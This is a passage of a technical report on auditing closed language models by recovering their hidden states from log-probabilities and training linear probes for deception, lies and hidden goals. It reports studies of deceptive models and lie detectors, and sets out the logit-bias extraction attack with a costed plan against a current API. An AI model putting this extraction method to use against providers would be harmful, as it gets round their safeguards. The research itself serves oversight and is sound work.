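The argument that recovery adds nothing applies only when the auditor already has all the logits. Twenty visible scores don't determine ĝ, so if the auditor can obtain the missing scores, the recovered state will contain far more information than the visible scores alone. For the colour of Qwen's target, the possible gain is from 0.48 to about 0.85.

The number of scores explains only part of that gap. A probe on L fixed tokens reached 0.84 with fewer than 42 scores, about twice as many as the display provides. Each of its weights always applies to the same token, whereas a top-20 display may include a token's score for one question and omit it for the next, leaving only an upper limit on the missing score. An auditor who can request scores for particular tokens is therefore in a much better position than one who receives the top 20.

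Knowing WG could help even with the top 20. Suppose the auditor has fully recovered the states of some reference prompts, with mean μ̂ and covariance K̂. A new prompt gives 19 score differences, y = Aĝ. A natural estimate of its state is

ĝ_est = μ̂ + K̂Aᵀ(AK̂Aᵀ)⁻¹(y − Aμ̂)

This estimate matches the visible scores and fills in the state's other directions based on how the directions varied together in the reference prompts. It would be the best linear estimate if the choice of visible tokens didn't depend on the state.

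In the toy model, the top two scores showed that the second entry of g was 1 but gave no information about the first. If the entries had mean zero, equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 in the reference prompts, the formula would estimate the first entry as 0.8, which is closer to the true value of 2 than the minimum-length guess of 0. But this estimate would also make the prompt look more typical than it is, a serious drawback for an auditor searching for rare behaviour.

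### How much of the prompt survives in the final state

Two lines of work suggest that the final hidden state keeps much of the information in the prompt, even though it has to predict only one token.

Nazir and colleagues recovered more prompts when their network received compressed log-probabilities from several steps of the reply. For Llama 2 Chat, exact recovery rose from 24.3% with one step to 51.1% when they trained on 32 steps and tested on 64. On unfamiliar coding prompts, exact recovery reached 60.5%, compared with 16.9% for the best earlier method. When the hidden prompt was "Tell me about a time when you felt afraid", the network produced "scared" within a few steps but "afraid" only after 22, by which time the model had written "fear".

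These gains overstate what the states add, because models often repeat or paraphrase their prompts, and an auditor can read those repetitions in the reply without log-probabilities. Hidden system messages, the instructions a developer places before the user's prompt, were much harder to recover. The one-step results are better evidence about a single state, but about three quarters of the prompts in those tests were not recovered exactly.

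In the same experiments, Nazir and colleagues also applied the 16-step network for Llama 2 Chat 7B to other models without retraining it. They used tokens shared by both vocabularies to find a hidden state of the original model that would give similar scores. The network's token F1, a measure of overlap between the true and recovered prompts, fell from 84.2 on the original model to 47.4 on Llama 2 13B and 37.7 on Mistral 7B Instruct. An auditor who transfers a probe from another model this way could lose a similar amount of information.

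Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, reconstructed ten-token prompts from the last-layer states of GPT-2 small. Working from left to right, they adjusted a trial input vector at each position until the model produced the known hidden state, then tested nearby tokens to find one that gave the same state. This method recovered 66.9% of 450 prompts exactly, and 97.5% of another 200 when it used more steps and candidate tokens. Most errors involved common words and punctuation, such as "the" and commas. Names, digits and technical terms were easier to recover.

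An outsider couldn't use this method on a closed model because it requires the model's weights. It also uses a hidden state for every position, and each state only has to identify one new token, so the results don't show that anyone could rebuild a whole prompt from its final state alone.

In principle, though, the final state may be enough to identify the prompt. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) proves that under standard conditions different prompts almost surely produce different hidden states. It concludes that when a probe fails, missing information isn't the reason. This holds for exact states, but rounding errors in the states an outsider recovers could hide very small differences between them.

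Even if a state determines the entire prompt, a linear probe may be unable to read a given property from it. Suppose a state has two entries, each either 1 or −1, and the property is present when they have the same sign. No straight line separates (1, 1) and (−1, −1) from (1, −1) and (−1, 1), so if all four are equally common, a linear probe can be right at most three quarters of the time. A neural network could detect the property easily. But a network powerful enough to reconstruct the prompt might also compute the property itself, in which case the auditor would learn little about what the closed model represents. *Grounding Probes* gives this as a reason to use linear probes.

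Linear probes can find information in the last layer that the model's chosen answer doesn't reveal. In one experiment in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), when the model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates, a probe on its final-layer residual stream identified the right one 73.9% of the time, 37 times better than chance. An outsider with complete logits could probably read much of the same information, because only the final normalization separates the residual stream from the hidden state that produces the logits. The experiment doesn't show that the last layer contains more information than the logits, since the right answer might even have had the second-highest logit.

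### The missing experiment

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a study of probes trained on hidden states recovered from a closed model. Researchers have tested the necessary steps separately.

| Study | Closed model? | Recovered W or states? | Linear probe? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nazir and colleagues | No | Yes | No, a neural network |
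| Fedzechkina and colleagues | No | No, chosen logits | Yes |
| Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries* | Yes | No, top-k probabilities | Yes |

Sam and colleagues come closest. They trained linear classifiers on the top probabilities from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini. On one task, detecting whether a system message had told the model to answer questions wrongly, the classifiers were right 85% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4o-mini. They were much worse at predicting whether an answer to a school maths problem was correct, with AUROCs of 0.56 and 0.55.

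Using log-probabilities might have improved those results. A linear classifier can barely distinguish probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001, but their natural logarithms differ by 4.6. A classifier trained on raw probabilities therefore misses most of what the less likely tokens could contribute.

Sam and colleagues did better by asking the model about 50 follow-up questions, such as whether it thought its answer was correct, and using the probability of "yes" each time. This raised the AUROCs on the maths problems to 0.77 and 0.73. In tests on open models, the method often matched or beat probes on the hidden state. The probability of "yes" relative to "no" depends only on the difference between two logits, so each question measures a new hidden state along one direction. Recovery gives thousands of measurements of a single state, but 50 well-chosen questions can evidently be more useful. An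 auditor should therefore compare any probe on recovered states with this cheaper method.

The first half of the missing experiment needs only an open model, such as Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers would save the true hidden states for several thousand labelled prompts, calculate what an API would return, and train the same penalized probe on the true states, the recovered states, the full log-probabilities and the top 20 scores. With exact scores and whitening, the first two probes must match, so researchers would learn more by measuring how quickly they diverge as the scores are rounded more coarsely, and how many labelled prompts the probe needs for each type of input. Testing on prompts from other datasets would show whether the probes detect deception in general or only the style of their training examples.

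The second half would repeat this on a closed model, where nobody outside the company can check the recovered states against the true ones. A good comparison would be a probe on an open observer model that reads the same prompts and replies. If it did as well as the probe on the recovered states, the auditor could get the same result from the text without paying for log-probabilities. The most informative test would use cases where the text gives no clue, such as the two models of Hollinsworth and colleagues that both deny having a hidden goal. If the recovered states separated those cases and the observer didn't, they would contain information about the closed model that the observer couldn't get from its text.

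## What one layer leaves out

An outsider can recover hidden states only from the last layer, whereas an insider can train a probe at every layer and keep the best one. How much accuracy the outsider loses depends on the property being probed. On open models, probes for some properties work best in the middle layers, while for others accuracy holds steady or keeps rising up to the last layer.

### Probe accuracy by depth

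Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025), in *Caught in the Act*, trained linear probes to separate deceptive from non-deceptive arguments written by Llama and Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tested whether probes can read the correct answer to an arithmetic problem from a model's hidden states, even when the model gets it wrong. Three of the studies described earlier also compared layers.

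| Study | Property | Early layers | Middle layers | Last layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxo and colleagues | Deceptive argument | About 50% accuracy | Peak, above 90% for the best models | Slightly below the peak |
| Adarsh and colleagues | Truth of a statement | Usually low | Peak | Below the peak |
| Fedzechkina and colleagues | Noise in an image, properties of one object | Below the peak | Peak | Typically comparable to the peak |
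| Kumar | Lying on instruction | AUROC above 0.98 by 15–20% depth | Above 0.996 | Above 0.996 |
| *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* | Correct answer | Low | Rising | Above 90% accuracy |

Kumar's results are hard to interpret, although they look the best for an outsider. An AUROC of 0.98 so early suggests that the probes were detecting the instruction to lie, so Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best layer. The best layers were then 8 of 26, 33 of 34, 23 of 48 and 27 of 62 for the four sizes of Gemma 3. These differences mean little, because almost every remaining layer scored above 0.996. Scores this close to perfect also can't reveal a modest loss of information near the final layer.

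Fedzechkina and colleagues compared layers only for image noise and for the object in the question. The evidence on other objects is less reassuring. For two of the four attributes they tested, probes on the best hidden layer of Qwen3-VL-8B reached 0.67 and 0.65, while probes on more than 500 final logits reached 0.51 and 0.50, no better than guessing. They also translated every layer's state into predicted scores for the variants of "yes" and "no". Probes on these scores, which were similar in number to the final logits but came from all the layers, reached 0.57 and 0.63. The earlier layers evidently held information about the other objects that the chosen final logits lacked, though a full last-layer state might still contain it.

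An insider can also combine layers. Hollinsworth and colleagues built some of their simpler lie detectors by training a separate probe on each of six layers and averaging the scores. On the training data, every layer's probe had a loss of 0.51 or less, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess. Averaging lets one layer's mistakes cancel another's, but an outsider can't do this because they have only one layer.

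### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably comes from what the model has to output next. In the arithmetic experiments, the property was the answer the model was about to write. The last layers have to represent that answer well, so accuracy rises with depth. The probes could recover the numbers in the problem almost perfectly at layer 5, but predicted the result accurately only in deeper layers. This suggests the probes were reading a result the model had computed rather than doing the arithmetic themselves.

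The truth experiments had almost the opposite design. Adarsh and colleagues read the state at the last token of the prompt, and they wrote their prompts so that the model's first output was always a closing bracket, followed by the choice between "Yes" and "No". At the position they probed, the last layer therefore had to predict the same token whether the completion would be true or false. This makes a decline after the middle layers unsurprising, and a probe placed one token later might have shown a different pattern.

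Token position matters within a single layer too. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) trained probes on R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering, to predict whether its next intermediate answer to a maths problem would be correct. The probes' accuracy rose steeply over the first 10% of the reasoning that led to the answer, barely changed for most of the rest, and rose again in the last 10%. An auditor who reads the last layer too early could miss a property that would be easy to detect a sentence later.

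For multiple-choice questions, the useful position may be inside the prompt. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) looks for signs of correctness at each option as well as at the end, and its preliminary analysis found patterns consistent with a separation between right and wrong options at several layers and positions. An outsider can recover the state at any of these positions by ending the prompt there. Tokens can't attend to later ones, so the state is the same as in the full prompt. However, chat interfaces usually add markers after the user's message, so the recovered state belongs to the last marker instead.

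Probe accuracy also depends on the model. Boxo and colleagues' probes were at chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters and reached 70 to 80% on those above 7 billion. They exceeded 90% only on the versions trained to reason. The team also counted the separate directions that encode deception by repeatedly training a probe, removing its direction from the states and training another. They found about 20 in a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters and nearly 100 in one with 14 billion. If the last layer has similar redundancy, an outsider could lose several directions to rounding and still detect deception.

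Another possible disadvantage of the last layer is that a probe trained there on bare statements could fail on prompts that include a misleading document, even if it scores as well as a middle-layer probe on more bare statements. Adarsh and colleagues measured the angle between a statement's truth vectors with and without background text in the prompt. The vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and closest in direction around layer 15 in Llama and Mistral, or between layers 20 and 25 in two smaller models. For most datasets the angle then stayed about the same. But when the background contradicted what the model had learned in training, the angle grew again in the later layers of three of the four models.

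### What the last layer can afford to drop

Later tokens don't attend to the last layer's output, so that layer can discard information the model will need later. As the equations in *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) show, attention at each layer computes a key and a value for every earlier token from the state that the previous layer produced for that token. The key helps determine how strongly a later token attends to the earlier one, and the value carries the information that the later token receives. No layer follows the last one to turn its output into keys and values, so that output goes only to the final normalization and the output matrix W, where it affects a single prediction.

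Suppose a text begins "The Danube flows into the Black Sea. It rises in". When the model processes "Danube", its middle layers may bring together several facts about the river, including its source in Germany. At that position, the last layer only has to predict a word such as "flows". The fact about Germany can stay in the keys and values that the middle layers stored for "Danube", and the model can retrieve it at "rises in". An outsider who recovers the last-layer state at "Danube" may therefore not find the fact about Germany there.

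In gpt-oss-120b, the 36 layers together produce 103,680 numbers for each token, and the outsider can recover 2,880 of them, up to the unknown transformation. But the layers share much of their information. Each block adds its update to the residual stream, so information is lost only if a later update cancels it. Fedzechkina and colleagues note that this design tends to hinder compression, which may be why the last layer did about as well as the best one in their comparison.

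Models sometimes hold information that their answers don't express, and these are the cases where an auditor would benefit most from a probe. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim et al., 2026) studied OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. On rare facts from that data, linear probes reached 84% and the models' own answers reached 54%, though the gap narrowed in larger models. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ye, Wong et al., 2026) found a more extreme case in Gemma-2-9B. On a task that requires keeping track of nested brackets, probes read the current nesting depth with 82.0% accuracy, but the model answered none of the problems correctly.

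An outsider could detect such knowledge only if it reaches the last layer, which it sometimes does. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, the probe used the final layer and found the right answer for most of the questions the model got wrong. The arithmetic probes also worked in deep layers when the model's answer was wrong. But in both cases, the hidden information was a candidate for the next output. A long-term goal, or a belief about who is reading, might have much less influence on the next token, so failing to find it with a last-layer probe would be weak evidence that the model lacks it.

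### Deeper weights and deeper activations

Khilar used a toy model to show that outputs don't determine the weights of the layer below the recovered states, so an outsider can't fully work out that layer from them. Each input to the toy consists of 8 numbers, which a matrix expands into a vector of width 64. A feed-forward block with 32 neurons then transforms the vector. The block's first matrix, W₁, has 32 × 64 = 2,048 parameters, but its inputs always lie in the same 8-dimensional subspace, so how W₁ acts on the other 56 dimensions doesn't affect the outputs. Khilar changed W₁ substantially in those dimensions, which account for 32 × 56 = 1,792 parameters, or 87.5% of the matrix, and the outputs stayed the same to within about 10⁻¹⁴.

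The percentage is 56/64, which follows from the toy model's design. At the last layer, GPT-2 Small's states varied measurably in 757 of 768 directions. If the inputs to one of its inner layers varied in as many directions, the same argument would leave only about 1.4% of that layer's first matrix undetermined. But Khilar also shows that outputs don't determine some other features. For example, adding two neurons with identical inputs and opposite outputs increases the block's width from 32 to 34 without changing any prediction.

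These claims are about weights, but a probe reads activations. The change to W₁ affects only dimensions that no input uses, so W₁x is the same for every possible input x. Every activation in the toy is therefore unchanged, and an insider's probe would give the same scores on both versions. An auditor can lack most of a layer's weights and still have complete information about its activations.

A model's outputs don't determine its inner activations. Suppose one block writes a vector into the residual stream and a later block subtracts it before anything else reads it. A second model that omits both steps would give the same logits for every prompt. Someone with access to the first model's activations could train a probe on the temporary vector, but an API user couldn't tell the two models apart with any number of queries.

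The recovered states still give some clues to the computation in earlier layers. In Khilar's toy model, the states spanned 40 dimensions, but small neighbourhoods of them varied in only 7 or 8. This is typical of a curved surface. A circle, for example, needs two dimensions to contain it, although each short piece of it is nearly a line. The gap showed that the model had passed its inputs through a narrow stage and then transformed them nonlinearly. In a control without that stage, the two figures were 64 and 62. An outsider can therefore learn something about the shape of the computation, but not what any particular inner state represents.

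### Asking a follow-up question

An auditor can bring some of the stored information to the last layer by adding text to the prompt. After the Danube example, the auditor could append "In which country does this river rise?" and recover the state from which the model begins its answer. Predicting the next token now depends on the fact about Germany, so attention retrieves it from the earlier positions. The added text doesn't change the keys and values already stored there.

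*What Am I Missing?* (2026) gives some evidence that a question can expose information in this way. In its experiments, a student model wrote a question for a stronger teacher before finishing a problem. Before the teacher replied, a probe on the student's hidden state predicted whether the student's final answer would be right. The probe's Brier score (the average squared error of its predicted probabilities) was 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for Qwen3-14B, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. The paper concludes that writing the question shifts the hidden state in a way that indicates how well the model will do.

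The follow-up questions that Sam and colleagues asked closed models may have worked in a similar way, although the researchers recovered no hidden states. Part of the improvement in predicting correct maths answers may have come from stored information that the state before the answer didn't expose. The questions could also have helped by making the model check its work.

Research on low logit rank provides a more systematic way to choose and combine such questions. In *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) consider a large matrix with one row for each prompt. Each column pairs a piece of appended text with one possible next token, and each entry is that token's centred log-probability after the prompt and the appended text. Sam and colleagues' method in effect samples about 50 columns of this matrix.

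If nothing is appended to the prompts, the matrix has rank at most h, as earlier sections explained. The architecture doesn't guarantee this limit across many different continuations, because each one could add another h dimensions. If the whole matrix nevertheless has rank d, then each prompt has a single vector of d numbers that linearly determines the scores after every continuation. An outsider could estimate that vector with a singular value decomposition, up to an unknown invertible transformation, and train a linear probe on it. The vector would summarise everything in the prompt that influences the scores after the tested continuations, whichever layer the model stored it in.

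Real models have low logit rank only approximately. Golowich and colleagues tested OLMo2-1b with 4,000 prompts and 4,000 continuations of 1 to 20 tokens. They approximated the resulting logit matrix at ranks d from 5 to 500 and found that the average error fell roughly as d⁻⁰·¹. At that rate, halving the error requires a rank about 1,000 times higher. The error barely changed when they used only part of the matrix, which suggests that the pattern would hold for a larger matrix. They also prove that an algorithm with access to logits can learn such a model efficiently, but the proof requires the error to fall much faster with rank than it did in the experiment.

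The low-rank structure is still useful. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* showed that one can generate a model's response to a prompt by querying the model only on unrelated prompts, which would be impossible if the matrix had no shared structure. The concern for an auditor is that a low-rank approximation keeps whatever strongly affects many continuations, so a hidden goal that matters in only a few situations could be lost in the approximation error.

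The auditor could avoid the approximation by recovering a full state after each of several questions and giving the probe all of those states. With 50 questions and a width of 4,096, this takes about 205,000 scores per prompt, compared with 100 for the "yes" and "no" scores alone. It also multiplies the number of weights in the probe by 50, so the auditor would need more labelled prompts or a stronger penalty.

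Follow-up questions change what the auditor is measuring, because the model is responding to a different prompt. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer, the auditor asks whether it was correct, and a probe on the new state detects the error. The model may have represented the error while answering, or only after the auditor asked. In the second case, the probe result is weak evidence about whether the model knowingly gave a false answer. A question about honesty may also make the model behave as if someone is testing it.

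Neutral text would make a useful control. If a probe works as well after "Continue:" as after a direct question, the question probably didn't create the information. Another option is to supply the answers instead of asking about them. Hollinsworth and colleagues put the lie into one copy of the transcript and the truthful answer into another, then subtracted the truthful copy's probe score from the lying copy's. An outsider with recovered states could make the same comparison at the last layer, on any interface that accepts a prewritten reply. Neither method recovers information from hidden reasoning that the provider has removed from the conversation, because the keys and values for those tokens are removed too.

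### Steering and causal tests

Researchers test whether a model uses a direction by adding a vector to its hidden state, which they call steering. At the final hidden state, an outsider can do the equivalent through the logits. If the added vector is δ, the new logits are

z′ = W(g + δ) = z + Wδ

Adding δ to g therefore has the same effect as adding Wδ to the logits. Some APIs accept a logit bias, a number that the customer chooses and the server adds to a token's logit. With a bias for every token, the customer could reproduce any steering of g. In the toy model with four tokens, g = (2, 1) gives logits of 2, 1, 3 and 1. Adding δ = (0, 1) to g changes them to 2, 2, 4 and 0. Adding biases of 0, 1, 1 and −1 to the original logits gives the same result.

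The outsider can calculate Wδ from the logits without knowing G. A common choice for δ is the mean hidden state for honest answers minus the mean for deceptive ones, so Wδ is the difference between the mean logit vectors for those two sets of answers. If the customer adds this same bias at every step, it has the same effect as adding δ to the final hidden state throughout the reply, because the model uses that state only to compute logits through W.

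An insider might instead add δ to the last internal vector x before the final normalization. With RMSNorm and no offset, and ignoring the tiny ε, the logits become

z′ = (‖x‖ / ‖x + δ‖) z + (√h / ‖x + δ‖) WΓδ

The first term rescales the original logits, as changing the sampling temperature would, and the second adds a bias. Both factors depend on x, so a fixed bias can only approximate this kind of steering.

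Steering at the last layer reveals very little about how the model reached its prediction. A bias that favours "True" over "False" will make the model write "True" more often, whether or not it assessed the statement. Steering earlier layers is more informative because the rest of the model then processes the change. Adarsh and colleagues added truth vectors to the residual stream and counted how often the model's answer switched between true and false. For Llama without background text, every test answer switched in seven of the eight datasets, and 71% switched in the eighth. For Qwen, the share ranged from 45% to 100%. Across the four models, the most effective layers were between 12 and 19, which an outsider cannot access.

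A readable signal at the last layer doesn't show where an intervention would work. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 small decoders to translate activations throughout a 70-billion-parameter Llama model into predicted next tokens. Changing activations did not always have the greatest effect in the components where a behaviour was most visible.

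Insiders can also trace a probe's score back to individual words in the prompt. Hong and colleagues split each hidden state into contributions from the input tokens and followed these through the layers. They masked the tokens that contributed most to a probe's signal of untruthfulness. On one set of factual prompts, misleading text had reduced Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 60.6% to 3.3%, and masking restored it to 59.2%. An outsider can't follow the contributions, but could delete one word at a time and see how the recovered state changes. This takes at least one extra query per word and misses words that have an effect only in combination.

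Outsiders can test what causes a model's answers mainly by editing its text. Ye, Wong and colleagues altered one step in a model's written reasoning, removed the steps after it, and measured how much this reduced the right answer's lead in logits over the highest-scoring wrong answer. The calculation needs only differences between logits, which log-probabilities provide. On a set of logic problems, the lead shrank by 84% for Llama-3.1-8B and 21% for a DeepSeek model. Gemma-2-9B solved 99% of the problems, but its lead grew by 53%, so its answers evidently didn't depend on its written reasoning. An auditor could run this test on a closed model that accepts edited reasoning to find out whether the written steps affect the answer, but not which internal states carry that effect.

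## What today's interfaces let an outside auditor do

Recovering a full hidden state takes thousands of log-probabilities from a single generation step. As of late 2026, OpenAI returns none for its strongest models and appears to return a few for some others, while Google has stopped returning them for Gemini 3. An outside auditor therefore can't use log-probabilities to recover hidden states from these models. Some useful checks need only 20 log-probabilities, or plain text, but most of them don't involve a hidden state.

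### Where the scores came from in 2024

In 2024, as now, no provider displayed thousands of scores. OpenAI's API showed five log-probabilities at each step, and researchers obtained the rest by using logit bias, which OpenAI lets users set from −100 to 100.

Carlini and colleagues used the most likely token, R, as a reference. They added a large bias B to another token, i, which pushed it into the display. The API then returned

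y_i = z_i + B − c and y_R = z_R − c

where c is the constant shared by all tokens in that request. Subtracting one from the other gives the difference between the original logits:

z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

For example, suppose R has a logit of 20 and token i has a logit of 3. Adding a bias of 20 to token i raises its logit to 23. If all other tokens have negligible probability, the API returns log probabilities of about −0.05 for i and −3.05 for R. The difference is 3, and subtracting the bias gives −17, which is the original logit difference, 3 − 20.

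Each request returns scores for five tokens, R and four that the auditor chooses, so covering a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes 25,000 requests per prompt. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of requests by also using the bias to make the model repeat one token, so that each reply contained scores for several steps.

OpenAI blocked this method in March 2024. In the forum thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, a user reported that a bias still affected which token the model chose but no longer changed the returned log-probabilities. Customers could therefore no longer use a bias to choose which tokens' log-probabilities they saw. A user in *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?* noticed the same change, and also that the API could now show 20 log-probabilities instead of 5.

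OpenAI could have removed logit bias. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2024 that this would stop the recovery, since they knew of no way to obtain full outputs without it. But customers use the setting to block words and control the form of a reply. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of tokens the customer wants to forbid. They also considered limiting the number of biased requests per prompt, but the provider would then have to track every customer's queries and pool them across accounts.

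Google also changed its API after the disclosure. It later introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI cloud service, with up to 20 alternatives per step (*Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). Access was uneven. One developer hit a daily limit after three requests (*Get logprobs at output token level*). Another received log-probabilities from two Gemini 3 previews until the API began to reject the requests (*Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*). When a user asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug, a reply on Google's forum described their absence as intended for all 3.x models (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*).

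### What current models return

OpenAI does not provide log-probabilities when a model is reasoning, meaning that it writes hidden text before it answers. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models, listed both log-probabilities and logit bias as unsupported for reasoning models in August 2025. The newest models let customers choose how much reasoning to use. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove the log-probability settings from a request unless the reasoning effort is "none". This implies that a model accepts those settings when its reasoning is off, and a user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got log-probabilities from two earlier models that way.

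GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off. For Astra, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also rules out log-probabilities explicitly.

| Models | Log-probabilities | As of |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | None | September 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | None | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Apparently available with reasoning off | November 2026 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | None | 2026 |
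| Gemini 2.5 | Top 20 on Vertex AI | Retirement set for October 16, 2026 |

The retirement date comes from Google Cloud's *Vertex AI release notes* (2026). Anthropic's API returned no log-probabilities in 2025. DeepSeek's API returned up to 20 for its chat model that year and none for its reasoning model. However, DeepSeek publishes its weights, so researchers can read the hidden states directly.

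However many prompts the auditor sends, 20 scores per prompt aren't enough to recover the output layer, because each new prompt adds far more unknowns than equations. The methods described earlier for estimating a state from 20 scores all require WG, so they can't work from these scores alone. Partial estimation is realistic mainly when someone has built a closed product on an open model, because the open model's output matrix can then substitute for the closed model's.

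Full recovery may still be possible where the API lets customers set a logit bias. An auditor can raise a token's bias until the model chooses that token, then work out the token's logit from the bias that was needed. Carlini and colleagues' best version needs no log-probabilities and takes about 3.7 requests per logit. An auditor who follows Nazir and colleagues in using the same 4,097 tokens for every prompt doesn't need W. Collecting these logits for 5,000 prompts would take about 76 million requests. With 50-token prompts and GPT-6 Luna's launch prices ($0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens), that would cost about $420.

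It is unclear whether this would work. OpenAI still documents logit bias, and its GPT-6 guide doesn't list it among the settings to remove, but neither fact establishes that the GPT-6 models apply it. The method combines about 15,000 replies into one hidden state, so any variation between identical requests corrupts the result. OpenAI could also easily notice such traffic.

Without logit bias or log-probabilities, an auditor can only estimate probabilities by sampling many replies. Measuring a log-probability to within about 0.1 takes roughly 100 occurrences of the token. For a token with a probability of one in a million, that means 100 million replies.

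### Noticing that a model has changed

Model updates are the easiest to audit with logits. Finlayson and colleagues proposed storing enough of a model's logit vectors to span the subspace of vectors it can produce. The auditor later collects a new vector and uses least squares to check whether a linear combination of the stored ones can reproduce it. A large residual means that the model's output matrix, W, has changed.

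In a test on successive training checkpoints of Pythia-70M, an output from step 120,000 fitted the stored vectors from that checkpoint but not those from the checkpoints just before and after it. The test is so sensitive because two different h-dimensional subspaces overlap little when the vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens.

The first three columns of the table give Finlayson and colleagues' interpretation of the possible results. The last column is derived and gives the consequences for a probe trained on recovered states.

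| Logits | Subspace | Likely cause | Existing probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update | Still valid |
| Changed | Same | New hidden prompt, or training that left W alone | Same coordinates, but needs retesting |
| Changed | Changed in a few dimensions | LoRA update | Nearly the same coordinates if the auditor keeps the old matrix; needs retesting |
| Changed | Changed throughout | Full fine-tuning | Probably needs retraining |

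LoRA fine-tunes a model by adding a low-rank matrix to its weights, which takes less compute than full fine-tuning. Finlayson and colleagues left an efficient test for LoRA updates to future work, but counting dimensions might be enough. If the update to W has rank r, the old and new logit vectors together span at most h + r dimensions. For a width h of 4,096 and a rank of 16, the limit is 4,112, whereas full fine-tuning could bring the total to 8,192. But full fine-tuning may also change W mostly in a few directions, so the two could be hard to tell apart in noisy scores. A LoRA update to only the inner layers wouldn't change the subspace that the logits span.

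The same test can reveal that a company is selling someone else's open model, even if the company has added a hidden prompt. A match is strong evidence of copying, but Finlayson and colleagues warn that a mismatch doesn't rule it out, because slight fine-tuning of a copied model would also produce one.

The test requires more than h scores per output, since any h scores will fit some vector in the subspace. An auditor with 20 scores can only measure how much the log-probabilities normally vary, then send the same prompts again and compare. The auditor can detect a change this way but can't tell what changed.

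Zhang and colleagues offer a more specific check that does work with 20 scores. They search for a single number that, when added to all 20 log-probabilities, gives values that a given number format can represent. One response is enough to distinguish 32-bit logits from BF16. If the format changes, the provider has altered how it runs the model, even if the replies look the same.

Such checks are useful because the model behind a name can change. OpenAI introduced the name "chat-latest" in May 2026 and replaced the model behind it in June, August and October. On September 25, it fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded pictures, without changing either name. If the fix did not change W, Finlayson and colleagues' test would show that the logits for prompts with pictures had changed but the subspace had not.

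### Comparing two versions

Suppose an auditor has a deception probe for one version of a model and wants to know whether the next version is more honest. If the auditor repeats the whole recovery, the recovered states will differ from the new model's true states by a new unknown transformation. The old probe's accuracy could then fall to chance even if the new model represents honesty exactly as the old one did, and a careless auditor would report that the model's behaviour had changed.

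If W has barely changed, an auditor can avoid the problem by keeping the old matrix M = WG. Applying the old least-squares formula to the new logits then gives states in approximately the coordinates the probe was trained on. Using a fixed set of tokens, as Nazir and colleagues did, has the same effect.

The old probe may still fail because training has moved the direction that marks deception. The auditor can test for this by training a new probe on the new version's hidden states for labelled prompts. If the new probe works, the information is still there in a different direction. If it also fails, the last layer may no longer hold the information in a form a linear probe can read. Neither result shows that the model has become more or less honest, because honesty depends on the model's behaviour.

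Detecting small differences between versions also takes many test prompts. If a probe is right 90% of the time on one version and 87% on the next, the difference would be only two standard errors with separate test sets of about 900 prompts each. Testing both versions on the same prompts usually takes fewer, because some of the chance variation cancels.

### Reading an attribute or detecting a lie

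A privacy audit may test whether replies reveal a sensitive attribute, such as whether a photograph includes a person. Twenty scores can be enough, because the auditor is measuring what other customers could learn. Collecting them for 5,000 prompts of 200 tokens each would cost about $2 at GPT-6 Sol's launch price, assuming the model returns them with reasoning off.

A classifier that predicts the attribute on new prompts proves that the scores leak it. If the classifier fails, the auditor can only conclude that this classifier, with this many training examples, couldn't predict the attribute from the display. In Fedzechkina and colleagues' simulation of a top-20 display, for example, probes missed information that several hundred scores contained.

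Detecting deception requires better access because the evidence has to come from the hidden state rather than the text. Hidden states can't be recovered from the log-probabilities of any model in the table. An auditor could train a classifier on the top 20 scores, as Sam and colleagues did with fewer scores, and might find that it predicts whether a system message told the model to lie. This would support a claim about those instructions but would not establish that the model knew its answer was false.

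Withheld knowledge is harder still to detect. Even with full hidden states, an auditor could report only that the last layer contained a correct answer that the model didn't give. To claim that the model deliberately withheld it, the auditor would also have to show that it wasn't just a candidate that scored slightly lower than the answer given.

### Labels and controls

An outsider knows which statements are true but not which ones the model believes. This can make a poor probe look better than a good one. Suppose half the examples come from honest prompts and half from prompts telling the model to lie, but the model still answers 30% of the second half correctly. This is close to the lowest rate Kumar found. If the auditor labels every example in the second half "deceptive", a perfect lie detector will score 85%, while a probe that only detects the instruction to lie will score 100%. The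 auditor should first test whether the model gives the right answer when nothing encourages it to lie, and then check each answer before labeling it.

An auditor can use random labels for two controls. In the simpler one, the auditor shuffles the labels, retrains the probe and tests it on separate prompts. Accuracy should be about 50%, and a clearly higher figure suggests that the training and test sets overlap.

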